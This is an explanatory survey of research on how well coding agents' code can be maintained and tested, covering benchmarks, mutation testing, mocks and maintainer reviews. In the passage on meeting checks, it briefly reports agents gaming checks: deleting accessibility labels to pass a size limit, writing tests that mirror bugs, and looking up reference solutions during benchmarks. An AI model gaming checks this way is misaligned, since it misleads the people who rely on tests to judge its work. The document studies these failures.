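*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* tested agents that had more freedom and worked for longer. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects, each made up of three real changes in their original order. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once on its own. Hidden tests check every change. The researchers ran five coding systems with two models,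 GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

One episode comes from a project that reads patches, which are files listing changes to code. The first task was to add a function that creates a `PatchSet` from a piece of text. The developers and the agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek's model, wrote almost the same line:

```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers
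return cls(data.splitlines())    # agent
```

Both versions pass the text to existing code that reads it line by line. `StringIO` makes the text behave like an open file, so each line keeps the newline character at its end. `splitlines()` removes those characters, which made the hidden tests fail.

The second task was to let programmers pass text directly to `PatchSet`. The agent used `StringIO` and passed the tests when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, used `splitlines()` again and failed. It never saw the tests, so it had no sign that its first attempt was wrong. The second agent in the shop made the same mistake when it copied `format_date`.

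Across all the pairs, agents' completion rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The rate was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the rates differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

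The loss rises to 14.0 points if success also requires the tests from earlier changes to pass. In this table, the two success columns use that stricter standard, and the last column counts only the new task:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
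| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code was failing earlier tests before the new task began. The 1.9% applies only to these pairs, and it means that agents almost never fixed the old failure while completing the new task. This is unsurprising, because nobody had told them about the failure.

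Many of these failures probably came from tasks that an agent had never finished, rather than from working features that it had broken. Most of the systems completed only about half of the first tasks, and the weakest completed far fewer. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task. A team with good tests would have sent much of this work back instead of building on it. Neither model is among today's strongest, so newer ones would probably leave fewer failures.

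The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all earlier tests. The researchers also removed 28 cases in which the new task was already complete or an error prevented them from checking. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better). The researchers conclude that agent-written code that passes all earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

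That conclusion is slightly too strong, because it relies on the score that combines the new task with the earlier tests. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse in the same cases. The confidence interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a small disadvantage is still possible. These cases are also the easier ones, because the agent's code qualified only if the agent had succeeded at the earlier changes.

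Code that passed its tests could also cause failures later. In another episode, the agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which has no `xrange` function. The project's developers defined a replacement that worked throughout the file, but the agent changed only the code that the task used. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that still used `xrange`, and eight of ten tests failed. This failure is partly an artifact of the benchmark, because in a real project whoever added that code would have been working with the agent's version and could have noticed the error.

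### Why the two studies disagree

The agent-written functions in CodeThread had also passed existing tests, yet agents still did about five points worse when building on them. The results may differ because the second task in CodeThread always depends on the rewritten code, whereas 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier changes. The tests probably matter too, because SWE-Maintain uses tests chosen or written to check the earlier change, while CodeThread relies on whatever tests a project already had for the emptied functions. If CodeThread's tests miss more faults, more faulty code will pass.

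The studies agree that the usual code measures predict failure poorly. SWE-Maintain compared agents' earlier changes with the developers' on six measures, including size, complexity and how much other code depended on them. None of the six predicted when an agent would fail when building on its own code but succeed on the developers'. But there were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

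Both studies are also too short to detect slow damage, such as a duplicate that causes no trouble for years. CodeThread has two steps and SWE-Maintain has three. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and its typical change affects 17 lines in one file. The projects are public, so the models may have seen the developers' versions in training, which would make those versions easier for them to extend.

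### Does tidier code help agents?

If messy code makes agents' work harder, cleaning it up should help, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested this with six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair do the same things, but one has far fewer SonarQube warnings. For three pairs, agents made a clean codebase worse by copying logic, merging helpers into long functions and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messier codebase. Claude Code then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, or 660 runs in total.

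The agent's work passed about the same share of hidden tests in both versions, averaging 91.3% in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code. With scores this high, the tasks may have been too easy for messy code to cause failures. In the cleaner versions, the agent read and wrote 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The savings varied a lot. On tasks that involved several parts of a program, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the cleaner code, but on tasks centred on one very complex function or class, it read 1.8% more. In one project, the cleanup had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with small, clearly named ones. The agent could search for the right name, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup had added helpers around the main logic without changing it, and the agent read 8% more. Across ten identical runs,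 the highest token use was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, so a difference of a few per cent on a single task is weak evidence of an effect.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and would benefit from evidence that clean code saves money. They chose the projects and wrote the tasks, most of which they designed to take the agent through the code where the two versions differ most, so the saving on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. The finding that agents were no more successful on clean code is more believable because it goes against SonarSource's interest. Each run was a single task, so the study can't show what happens over time. SlopCodeBench follows agents over many steps but has no matching set of clean starting points.

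### When people extend the code

CodeThread uses no human developers in its second step, because recruiting enough of them would have been impractical. But in 2025, people did most of the later work on agent-written code. In the AIDev projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, people made 88.6% of the later commits that changed code from supervised agents, and 85.7% of those that changed Devin's. Sawada and colleagues found that 21.8% of later commits to files that agents had created added new features, compared with 15.1% for files that humans had created.

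The first randomised trial of how easily people can extend AI-assisted code found no clear difference from code written without AI. The trial, reported in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some first added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Then 75 other participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI.

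Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could have made them much faster or moderately slower. Test coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, was about 70% in both groups, and code quality scores were nearly the same. In the first phase, nine of the 39 AI-assisted solutions contained new duplication, compared with four of the 37 others, but this didn't noticeably slow down the next developers as a group.

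The trial could reliably detect only large effects. The researchers had planned for 128 participants in the second phase, but with 75 they had about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to use participants' own estimates of how long they had worked. Borg works for CodeScene, whose code analysis tool supplied the quality scores, although the time measurements don't depend on it.

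The trial is also out of date because it ran in late 2024, when most of the AI users had tools that completed lines or answered questions. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so their code differs from code that an agent wrote and nobody read. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) attributes the lack of harm to conventional review. That may be right, but the trial didn't vary the amount of review, and only solutions that passed acceptance tests went on to the second phase.

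*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) is a more recent experiment with tools closer to today's. Participants built part of a website, either with an agent that wrote the code or with a chatbot that left the writing to them. They then extended their own code without the agent. Agent users did slightly better on this second task, but they had also completed the first one more accurately. Once the researchers accounted for that, the chatbot users did better. As in SWE-Maintain, much depended on whether the starting code worked. The result also depends on how well participants remembered and understood that code, since it came from their own first task.

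### Could agents regenerate the code instead?

Maintainability would matter much less if nobody had to modify old code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes treating the specification as the real program. People would review the specification, and agents could replace the code at any time. The shop could discard its three fee functions and generate one from the current rules instead of merging them.

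*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) goes further and questions whether agents should write human-readable code if no developer reads it. It cites as a precedent GeneXus, a tool whose users maintained a model of their system and didn't read the Cobol, Java or C# that the tool generated from that model. The comparison is imperfect because a conventional generator applies fixed rules that its users can learn to trust, while a language model may write a different program each time it receives the same specification.

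The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* raises several objections to regenerating code instead of maintaining it. An agent can change a well-organised program after reading only a small part of it, which takes less work than regenerating the program. Regeneration also discards the corrections people made while guiding the earlier version. And the old code, even if an agent wrote it, has passed review and testing and held up in real use, so people would have to check its replacement all over again.

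The post also cites Hyrum's law, which holds that if a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, documented or not. The shop's accountant might have a spreadsheet that reads the third column of the daily sales file. If a regenerated program puts the columns in a different order, it can meet the specification, pass every test and still break the spreadsheet. The team could add the column order to the specification, but only if somebody knew that it mattered.

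CodeThread provides some evidence for this objection, although it was designed for a different purpose. An agent rewrote functions from a description and a set of tests, which is regeneration on a small scale. The new functions passed the tests, but some checked inputs or handled errors differently, and later tasks failed more often. Bun's much larger port to Rust also let regressions through, even though the agents could translate the old code and check the result with an unusually thorough test suite.

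Generating code seems likely to get cheaper, and supporters of regeneration can argue that tests will improve too. But lower prices don't reduce the work of finding out what the old program did that nobody wrote down. If people have to repeat that work for every new version, regeneration may take more work than a small edit, even when the code is free.

*Disposable Implementations* (2026) makes a more limited proposal, citing the software engineer Max Kanat-Alexander, who places programs on a scale from disposable to durable. The position depends on how much harm a failure would do, how many people and systems rely on the program, and what it would cost to rewrite or maintain. A script that draws one sales chart is disposable, while a shop's payment system is durable. Kanat-Alexander argues that durable programs still need careful engineering, whoever writes them.

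The paper discusses whether a durable system could still have disposable code. Agents would replace the code but keep the requirements, the tests, the rules for how parts communicate and the records of how the system behaved in use. This could work for a small, precisely described part that little other code depends on, such as a function that calculates delivery fees. But the team would have to keep those documents and tests correct and consistent for as long as the system runs. If one page of the specification applies the €50 threshold before discounts and another applies it after, the shop has the same problem as it had with two fee functions.

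## What does a successful build or a passing test prove?

A team that lets agents write or replace code needs checks to show that the result works. Some checks only establish that the program can run, while others compare its results with known right answers. Suppose the online shop wants to take a percentage off a price. The function should return price × (1 − pct/100), but an agent writes this instead:

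```python
def apply_discount(price: float, pct: float) -> float:
    return price - pct
```

A 10% discount on a €200 coat should bring the price down to €180. This function returns €190.

### Building and running the program

The most basic check is to compile the program, which catches more errors in some languages than in others. Python's compiler checks only the grammar, so it rejects a missing bracket but accepts `return prcie - pct`, and the misspelt name causes an error only when that line runs. Rust's compiler rejects the misspelling. It also checks types, meaning the kinds of value that each function accepts and returns. In Python, a separate type checker does this, using labels such as `float`. It would report an error if the checkout passed the text "10%" to `apply_discount` instead of the number 10.

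The faulty function passes both checks because `price` and `pct` are both numbers, and Python can subtract one from the other. If a programmer defined separate types for money and percentages and forbade subtraction between them, the type checker would catch this mistake. It still wouldn't catch a formula that adds the percentage instead of taking it off.

Compile-only testing, which treats a successful build as enough, shows that the parts of a program fit together but not that its results are right. It is still worth doing because it would have caught the errors in the version of FastRender that Cursor published.

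Running the program catches more, including the misspelt name and any division by zero. Researchers call this kind of check an implicit oracle (Hill, 2026, *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*). An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and an implicit one relies on general signs of trouble, such as a crash. It would miss a coat that costs €10 too much, because the wrong price doesn't cause a crash.

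A test with an implicit oracle can also pass because the program crashed. Hill, an independent researcher, used a script to feed 16 forged files to a program that was supposed to reject them. The script counted any error as a rejection. The program failed to start every time, so the script reported 16 rejections.

### Coverage and assertions

Here are three tests for the discount function:

```python
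def test_returns_something():
    assert apply_discount(100, 10) is not None

def test_price_100():
    assert apply_discount(100, 10) == 90

def test_price_200():
    assert apply_discount(200, 10) == 180
```

`test_returns_something` runs the function's only line of working code, so line coverage is 100%, but the test passes whatever number the function returns. Hill cites Schuler and Zeller, who found a parser (a program that reads structured text) whose tests ran 83% of its statements without checking any of the parsed results. Coverage is more informative when it is low, since a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs.

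`test_price_100` checks for the right answer, but the faulty function still passes. Its result differs from the right one by pct × (price − 100)/100, which is zero when the price is 100. People like to use round numbers such as 100 when they work out percentages by hand. `test_price_200` fails because the function returns 190 instead of 180. An assertion checks the function only on the inputs in the test, so whoever writes it has to pick inputs for which likely mistakes give wrong answers.

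One way to catch tests like `test_price_100` is to run them on the code as it was before the fix. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that requires the tests an agent submits with its fix to fail on the original code. `test_price_100` would pass both before and after the fix, so it would be no evidence that the agent had fixed anything. This check isn't a complete safeguard, because a test can also fail on the old code for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that didn't exist yet.

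### Earlier tests and trusted implementations

Most teams also rerun all their earlier tests after each change, which catches regressions like the altered invoices. But *Test Coverage Won't Save You*, a blog post by the software company Forestwalk, points out that these tests only check that the code still does what it did before. If somebody had once written a test that mistakenly expected the coat to cost €190, that test would pass with the wrong price and fail when a programmer corrected it.

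A very large suite can also miss whole categories of fault. Hill cites Bilal and Mughal's report on an assistant for finding rental homes, whose suite grew to 1,553 tests in six weeks. The tests kept passing while users kept running into faults. Of 252 bug fixes, 110 were for faults that tests of single components couldn't detect, such as those that appeared only in a real browser or when all the parts worked together. The tests used fixed stand-ins for anything that couldn't be controlled, to keep the results predictable. In the shop, every test of a corrected `apply_discount` could pass while the checkout wrote 10% as 0.1 instead of 10 and charged €199.80 for the coat.

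If the shop has an older program that calculates discounts correctly, a programmer can run the old and new programs on thousands of random orders and compare the results. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, and the faulty formula would show up almost immediately because few random prices are exactly €100. Carlini used GCC in this way to find faults in the agents' C compiler.

Comparing two programs misses any fault they share. Hill once had a test that compared two runs of a program on the same runtime, the software that executes it. The test kept passing even though the results differed in 69 places from those on another runtime. Comparison is also difficult for new features, because there is usually no trusted program to compare them with.

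### Planted faults

To calculate a test suite's mutation score, a tool plants one small fault at a time in the original code and reruns the tests. The score is the share of valid faults that the tests detect. A fault is valid only if it changes what the program does. For example, replacing the discount formula with price × (100 − pct)/100 doesn't change the result, so no test should be expected to detect it.

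This table shows what happens with four faults planted in the correct discount function:

| Planted formula | Result for 100 and 10 (should be 90) | Result for 200 and 10 (should be 180) |
|---|---|---|
| price − pct | 90 | 190 |
| price | 100 | 200 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| price × (1 + pct/100) | 110 | 220 |

`test_returns_something` detects none of them, so it scores 0% despite full coverage. `test_price_100` detects three and scores 75%. `test_price_200` detects all four on its own, so adding `test_price_100` doesn't raise the score.

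Even a score of 100% doesn't prove that the function is right. A discount of 150% would give a negative price, and these tests don't check for that. The function has no line limiting discounts to 100%, so the tool can't alter one to reveal the gap. Planted faults also differ from real ones. Just and colleagues, whose work Hill summarises, studied 357 real faults and found that common types of planted fault were a good substitute for 73% of them, but that 17% had no good substitute among planted faults.

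Researchers have long disagreed about whether coverage and mutation scores predict how many real bugs a test suite will find. Studies of mostly human-written tests found that much of the apparent link arose because larger suites score higher on both measures and also find more bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, re-examined the question using over 100,000 tests that 11 language models had written for Java code. Each piece of code had one version with a real bug and another with the bug fixed.

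When the models wrote tests from the correct version, coverage and mutation scores both helped show which models' tests were better at catching bugs. The size of the suite made little difference. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage was no longer a reliable guide, and the researchers couldn't use mutation scores. Mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original code, because otherwise nobody can tell which failures the planted faults caused. To run it on the faulty `apply_discount`, a programmer would first have to remove `test_price_200`, the only test that had found the bug.

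Hill found out what happens when a tool skips this requirement. Hill had written a program that examines files of evidence for a claim and rejects false ones. To see how well the program's tests protected it, Hill disabled each of its 112 rejecting statements in turn. The tests detected only 37 of these changes. Hill then fixed four known faults, which added seven rejecting statements, and a second measurement reported that the tests detected all 119 changes.

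Two tests were failing before Hill's tool disabled anything, so every run failed, and the tool counted each failure as a detected fault. The true score was 39 out of 119. Hill's tool now checks that all the tests pass before it starts, as PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, does automatically.

The corrected score also shows how little it can help to fix known faults and add a test for each. Hill raised the score much more, to 112 out of 119, by writing 75 new tests, one for each rejecting statement that the original suite had failed to protect. That improvement was partly guaranteed, because Hill designed each test to fail when its statement was missing. These results come from one person's measurements of one program.

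### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

An agent often writes the tests after the code. If it reads `return price - pct` and works out the expected value from that line, it may write `assert apply_discount(200, 10) == 190`. A 10% discount on 200 should give 180, so this test passes on the faulty function and would fail if someone fixed it. Yet the test has full coverage and a definite expected value, and it would detect most faults that a tool planted in the function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, describes such assertions as a central unsolved problem.

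*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how often this happens, using the same 11 models and 318 faulty Java methods (functions that belong to a class). A test counted as misguided if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one. An earlier study had counted every test that passed on faulty code, but most of those are weak rather than misguided, because they also pass on the corrected code, as `test_price_100` does.

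One method in the study should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them differently. The faulty version returned "not equal" when comparing two copies of "abc" stored in different ways. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. Across the study, models that saw faulty code wrote far more misguided tests, and fewer tests that exposed the bug, than models that saw the corrected code.

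The researchers reduced the problem by having the model first describe what the method was meant to do and then write tests from the description alone. Showing the model both the description and the code didn't help much. On correct code, the new procedure caused no more false alarms than the usual one and covered about as much of the code, so a team could use it without knowing whether its code had bugs.

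This works only if the model can infer what the programmer intended. For `apply_discount`, the names make that fairly obvious. But the shop's old delivery code doesn't show that the owner now wants the €50 threshold to apply after discounts, so a test for that has to come from the owner's request.

### Meeting the check but missing the purpose

An agent told only to make `test_price_100` pass could write the correct formula, write `price - pct`, or make the function always return 90. The test would pass in all three cases, even though only the first is correct. Lattner saw signs of the same problem in the agents' C compiler.

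Forestwalk had a check that limited how much code its website sent to the browser. Its coding agents sometimes passed the check by deleting helpful messages or removing labels that blind users rely on, which the check did not prohibit. Forestwalk rewrote the failure message to list things the agents must not sacrifice, and reports that they then handled the trade-offs better, though it gives no figures.

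Tests can also be too strict, so a failed test doesn't always mean the code is wrong. OpenAI found this problem in coding benchmarks that reuse tests from real pull requests. Developers write those tests to check their own changes, so a different but valid solution to the same problem may fail them.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

The maintainers who decide what enters an open-source project consider more than whether the tests pass. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the project developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged none ready to merge.

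Four of those 15 had passed all the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other problems with code quality. One didn't implement the main functionality correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. Four is a tiny sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the developers' own solution on GitHub.

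In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

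Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The last reason is partly a matter of taste, but the first two are faults that the tests missed. GPT-5's patches had noticeably more quality problems than those from Anthropic's models.

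How success is judged also changes how capable a model appears. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when a maintainer has to accept the patch.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better instructions and feedback would solve many of the problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate is probably out of date.

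The FrontierCode benchmark has tested newer models. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, created it with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who wrote 150 tasks and defined what they would accept. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement that maintainers consider essential for merging. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the lesser requirements it meets. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

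In one task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of that warning. The maintainer had listed this as a reason to reject the patch.

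FrontierCode's scores aren't comparable with METR's, because FrontierCode uses tasks chosen for their difficulty and relies on language models to grade some aspects of quality. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later revision also gave zero to runs that had looked up the solution online, and Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

At least one maintainer has seen agents' patches improve. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for displaying command-line programs, now involve AI. Within about a year, the fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right.

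A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a patch works either, since all the repairs Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted were to changes that maintainers had already merged.

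## How strong are the tests that agents write?

Agents often write tests along with their code, and if nobody reads that code, the tests may be the main check on it. Recent studies seem to conflict on how good these tests are. In autumn 2026, two studies measured tests written by the same model, Claude Opus 5. The tests detected 55% of planted faults in one study and 82% in the other, where the tests written by the projects' own developers detected 63%.

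### Tests written from a specification

The lower figure comes from *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote complete test suites for 165 command-line programs. The agents saw only a specification of each program's behaviour, with a median length of about 5,600 words, and not the program itself. A team that wants tests for an unwritten program is in the same position.

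The researchers first ran each suite on the real program and discarded any test that failed, because such a test is wrong about what the program should do. They calculated the mutation score by running the remaining, valid tests on broken copies of the program, 74 on average, each of which violated one requirement in the specification. Separately, the agents wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications, and the last column shows how many of the benchmark's reference tests those programs passed:

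| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Cost per suite | Reference tests passed by the agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

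The top four models evidently interpreted the specifications correctly, since 88% to 96% of their tests were valid and their programs mostly worked. Yet even the best suites missed nearly half of the faults. A team that saw hundreds of valid, passing tests would probably expect them to catch many more.

Many of the misses came from inputs that the agents never tried. For example, the search command in ast-grep, a code search program, has to accept several files at once. Opus 5 caught a broken copy that ignored the second file because it had written a test with two files, but Sol missed it because it had tested the command with only one. Opus 5 also wrote some weak assertions. One of its tests generated a setup script for a particular command shell but checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so the test still passed when ast-grep produced a script for a different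 shell.

Opus 5 wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain, while Sol wrote about a fifth as many. Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning effort to 46.5% at its highest, but the cost per suite rose from $0.45 to $2.40. At its default setting, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Sol did at its highest effort, for slightly less money.

When the researchers also let Sol run the real program, 98.4% of its tests were valid, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Uncertainty about how the programs should behave therefore doesn't explain the low scores.

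The faults were unusually hard to detect. Egashira and colleagues selected and refined them to break as little else as possible, and 73% of them made exactly one reference test fail, out of a median of 679 per program. The reference suites detect every fault only because the researchers dropped any that the suites missed. A coding agent built these suites too, using each project's own tests and the working program's behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well people would do.

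The task was easy in another respect, because few real projects have such detailed specifications. Replacing the specification with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score on 30 programs from 25.5% to 4.0%. An agent can test an unwritten requirement only if it can find that requirement in the code.

### Tests that pass when a function does nothing

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did let agents read the code. Each of their 90 test-writing tasks describes untested behaviour in a real project. The agent must submit new tests and an accurate list of them. The tests must pass on the working code and fail when the researchers disable the part under test. A language model then checks the tests against a list of required cases that experienced engineers wrote.

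One task involved the function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The researchers disabled the function by replacing its whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test used a mailbox with two messages that the program had already seen. In that case the working function should also return 0 and change nothing, so the test still passed. The reference solution tested cases with a visible effect, such as deleting messages, which should reduce the mailbox from three messages to one.

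GPT-5.4's test is still useful because it would catch a version that processed old messages again. The shop's test for reprinted invoices has the same limitation. It requires a delivery fee of €0, so it catches the regression the programmer had in mind but would also pass if `delivery_fee` always returned 0. Such tests are dangerous when a suite contains no other kind. A stronger version of GPT-5.4's test would put one old and one new message in the mailbox and check that the function processes only the new one.

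Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents mostly test what a function should do and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. In the shop, an agent might check that a €60 order gets free delivery but not that a foreign order of the same size still costs €15 to deliver. They also found that agents sometimes misunderstand the code and test the wrong situation.

Models that wrote more tests tended to do worse at this stage of SWE Atlas, whereas larger suites tended to do better in TestSuiteBench. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. A SWE Atlas submission fails if even one test passes on the disabled code, so each extra test adds a risk, while an extra valid test in TestSuiteBench cannot lower the score.

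When the paper appeared in May 2026, the best agent completed 44% of the tasks. On Scale Labs' current *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 67%, Opus 5 62% and GPT-6 Astra 51%, each plus or minus five or six points. In July, Scale Labs changed the tasks because some newer models had been looking up the projects' own solutions. That should have made high scores harder to get, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

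### Mocks

Some code is hard to test because it depends on something outside the program. The shop can't charge a real card every time it tests the checkout. Programmers therefore use mocks, stand-ins that accept the same calls as a real component and return prepared answers.

A test with a good mock can catch faults that don't show in the final result. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment function that may call the bank up to three times, but may retry only after a timeout. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. The test checks that the payment succeeded and that the function made exactly two calls. A faulty version that keeps calling after the approval also reports success, but the test catches its third call, which with a real bank might authorise the payment twice.

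A mock can also leave a test with little to check. Here is a test of the shop's checkout, for an order with €45 of goods:

```python
def test_checkout_adds_delivery():
    with patch("checkout.delivery_fee", return_value=5):
        assert checkout_total(order) == 50
```

The `patch` line replaces `delivery_fee` with a mock that always returns 5. The test therefore checks that the checkout adds the fee to the price, but not whether €5 is the right fee. If a programmer later makes `delivery_fee` require the order's date as a second input and doesn't update the checkout, the real checkout will crash, but the test will still pass because this mock accepts any inputs. If somebody also replaced `checkout_total` with a mock that returns 50, the test would check no real code, because it would only compare a prepared answer with itself.

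In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, including 48,563 commits that agents wrote or co-wrote. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other commits that changed tests.

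Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In 282 projects with less agent activity, they were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They didn't judge whether each mock was necessary, so the study doesn't show whether agents use too many.

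Ning and colleagues studied the quality of mocks by removing them from tests for 165 pieces of Java and Python code and asking six language models and three coding agents to restore them. The agents' tests ran successfully more often than those from models without an agent's tools, especially in Java, but were no better at reproducing the behaviour of the original mocks or at catching faults like the third call to the bank. More time also helped the agents produce tests that ran, but it didn't make the mocks behave more like the originals. An agent that runs its tests can see when a mock makes them crash, but not when a mock gives an unrealistic answer.

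### Are human tests any better?

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, compared individual tests written by Claude with mainly human-written ones from Django, a framework for building websites, and pandas, a data analysis library. The main sample of Claude's tests came from Extractor, a tool for analysing Apple software that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks under Leith's direction. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had directly asked for them.

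Leith first undid the code change that came with each test, which should make the test fail. The tests failed in 96.6% of 298 cases for Claude, 97.7% of 350 for Django and 95.4% of 350 for pandas. Even a weak test fails when the change added a new function, because undoing the change removes the function and the test can't run.

Planted faults were harder to detect. When Leith planted them in the lines each change had touched, the accompanying tests detected 53% in Extractor, 48% in Django and 45% in pandas. When they were planted anywhere in the code that a test was estimated to cover, the tests detected 46%, 50% and 46%.

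AI agents also judged the design of each test, and Leith checked the most serious problems by hand. Six of 298 Claude tests, five of 342 Django tests and one of 344 pandas tests had critical flaws. One of the flawed Claude tests was meant to show that a search tries an exact match before a partial one. Its data contained only one item, so the search found that item even after Leith had deleted the exact-match step. One of the flawed Django tests was meant to check for an error and a warning at the same time, but the error stopped Python from checking for the warning.

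The results were similar for two larger projects, Quay and AWX. Of the tests written by recent Claude models, 3.7% had critical flaws in Quay and 2.9% in AWX. For Quay tests written by Opus 4.5 and earlier models, the share was 10.3%. The more pessimistic findings of older studies may therefore have been accurate for the models they tested.

Leith's study covers only Python and Claude, and Extractor may be easier to test than Django or pandas. Scoring individual tests also doesn't account for missing tests. But when Leith measured whole suites, Extractor's detected 58.8% of planted faults and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django detected 58.3%. Since a mature, mostly human-written suite can miss more than 40% of planted faults, a mutation score of 55% isn't necessarily worse than what people achieve.

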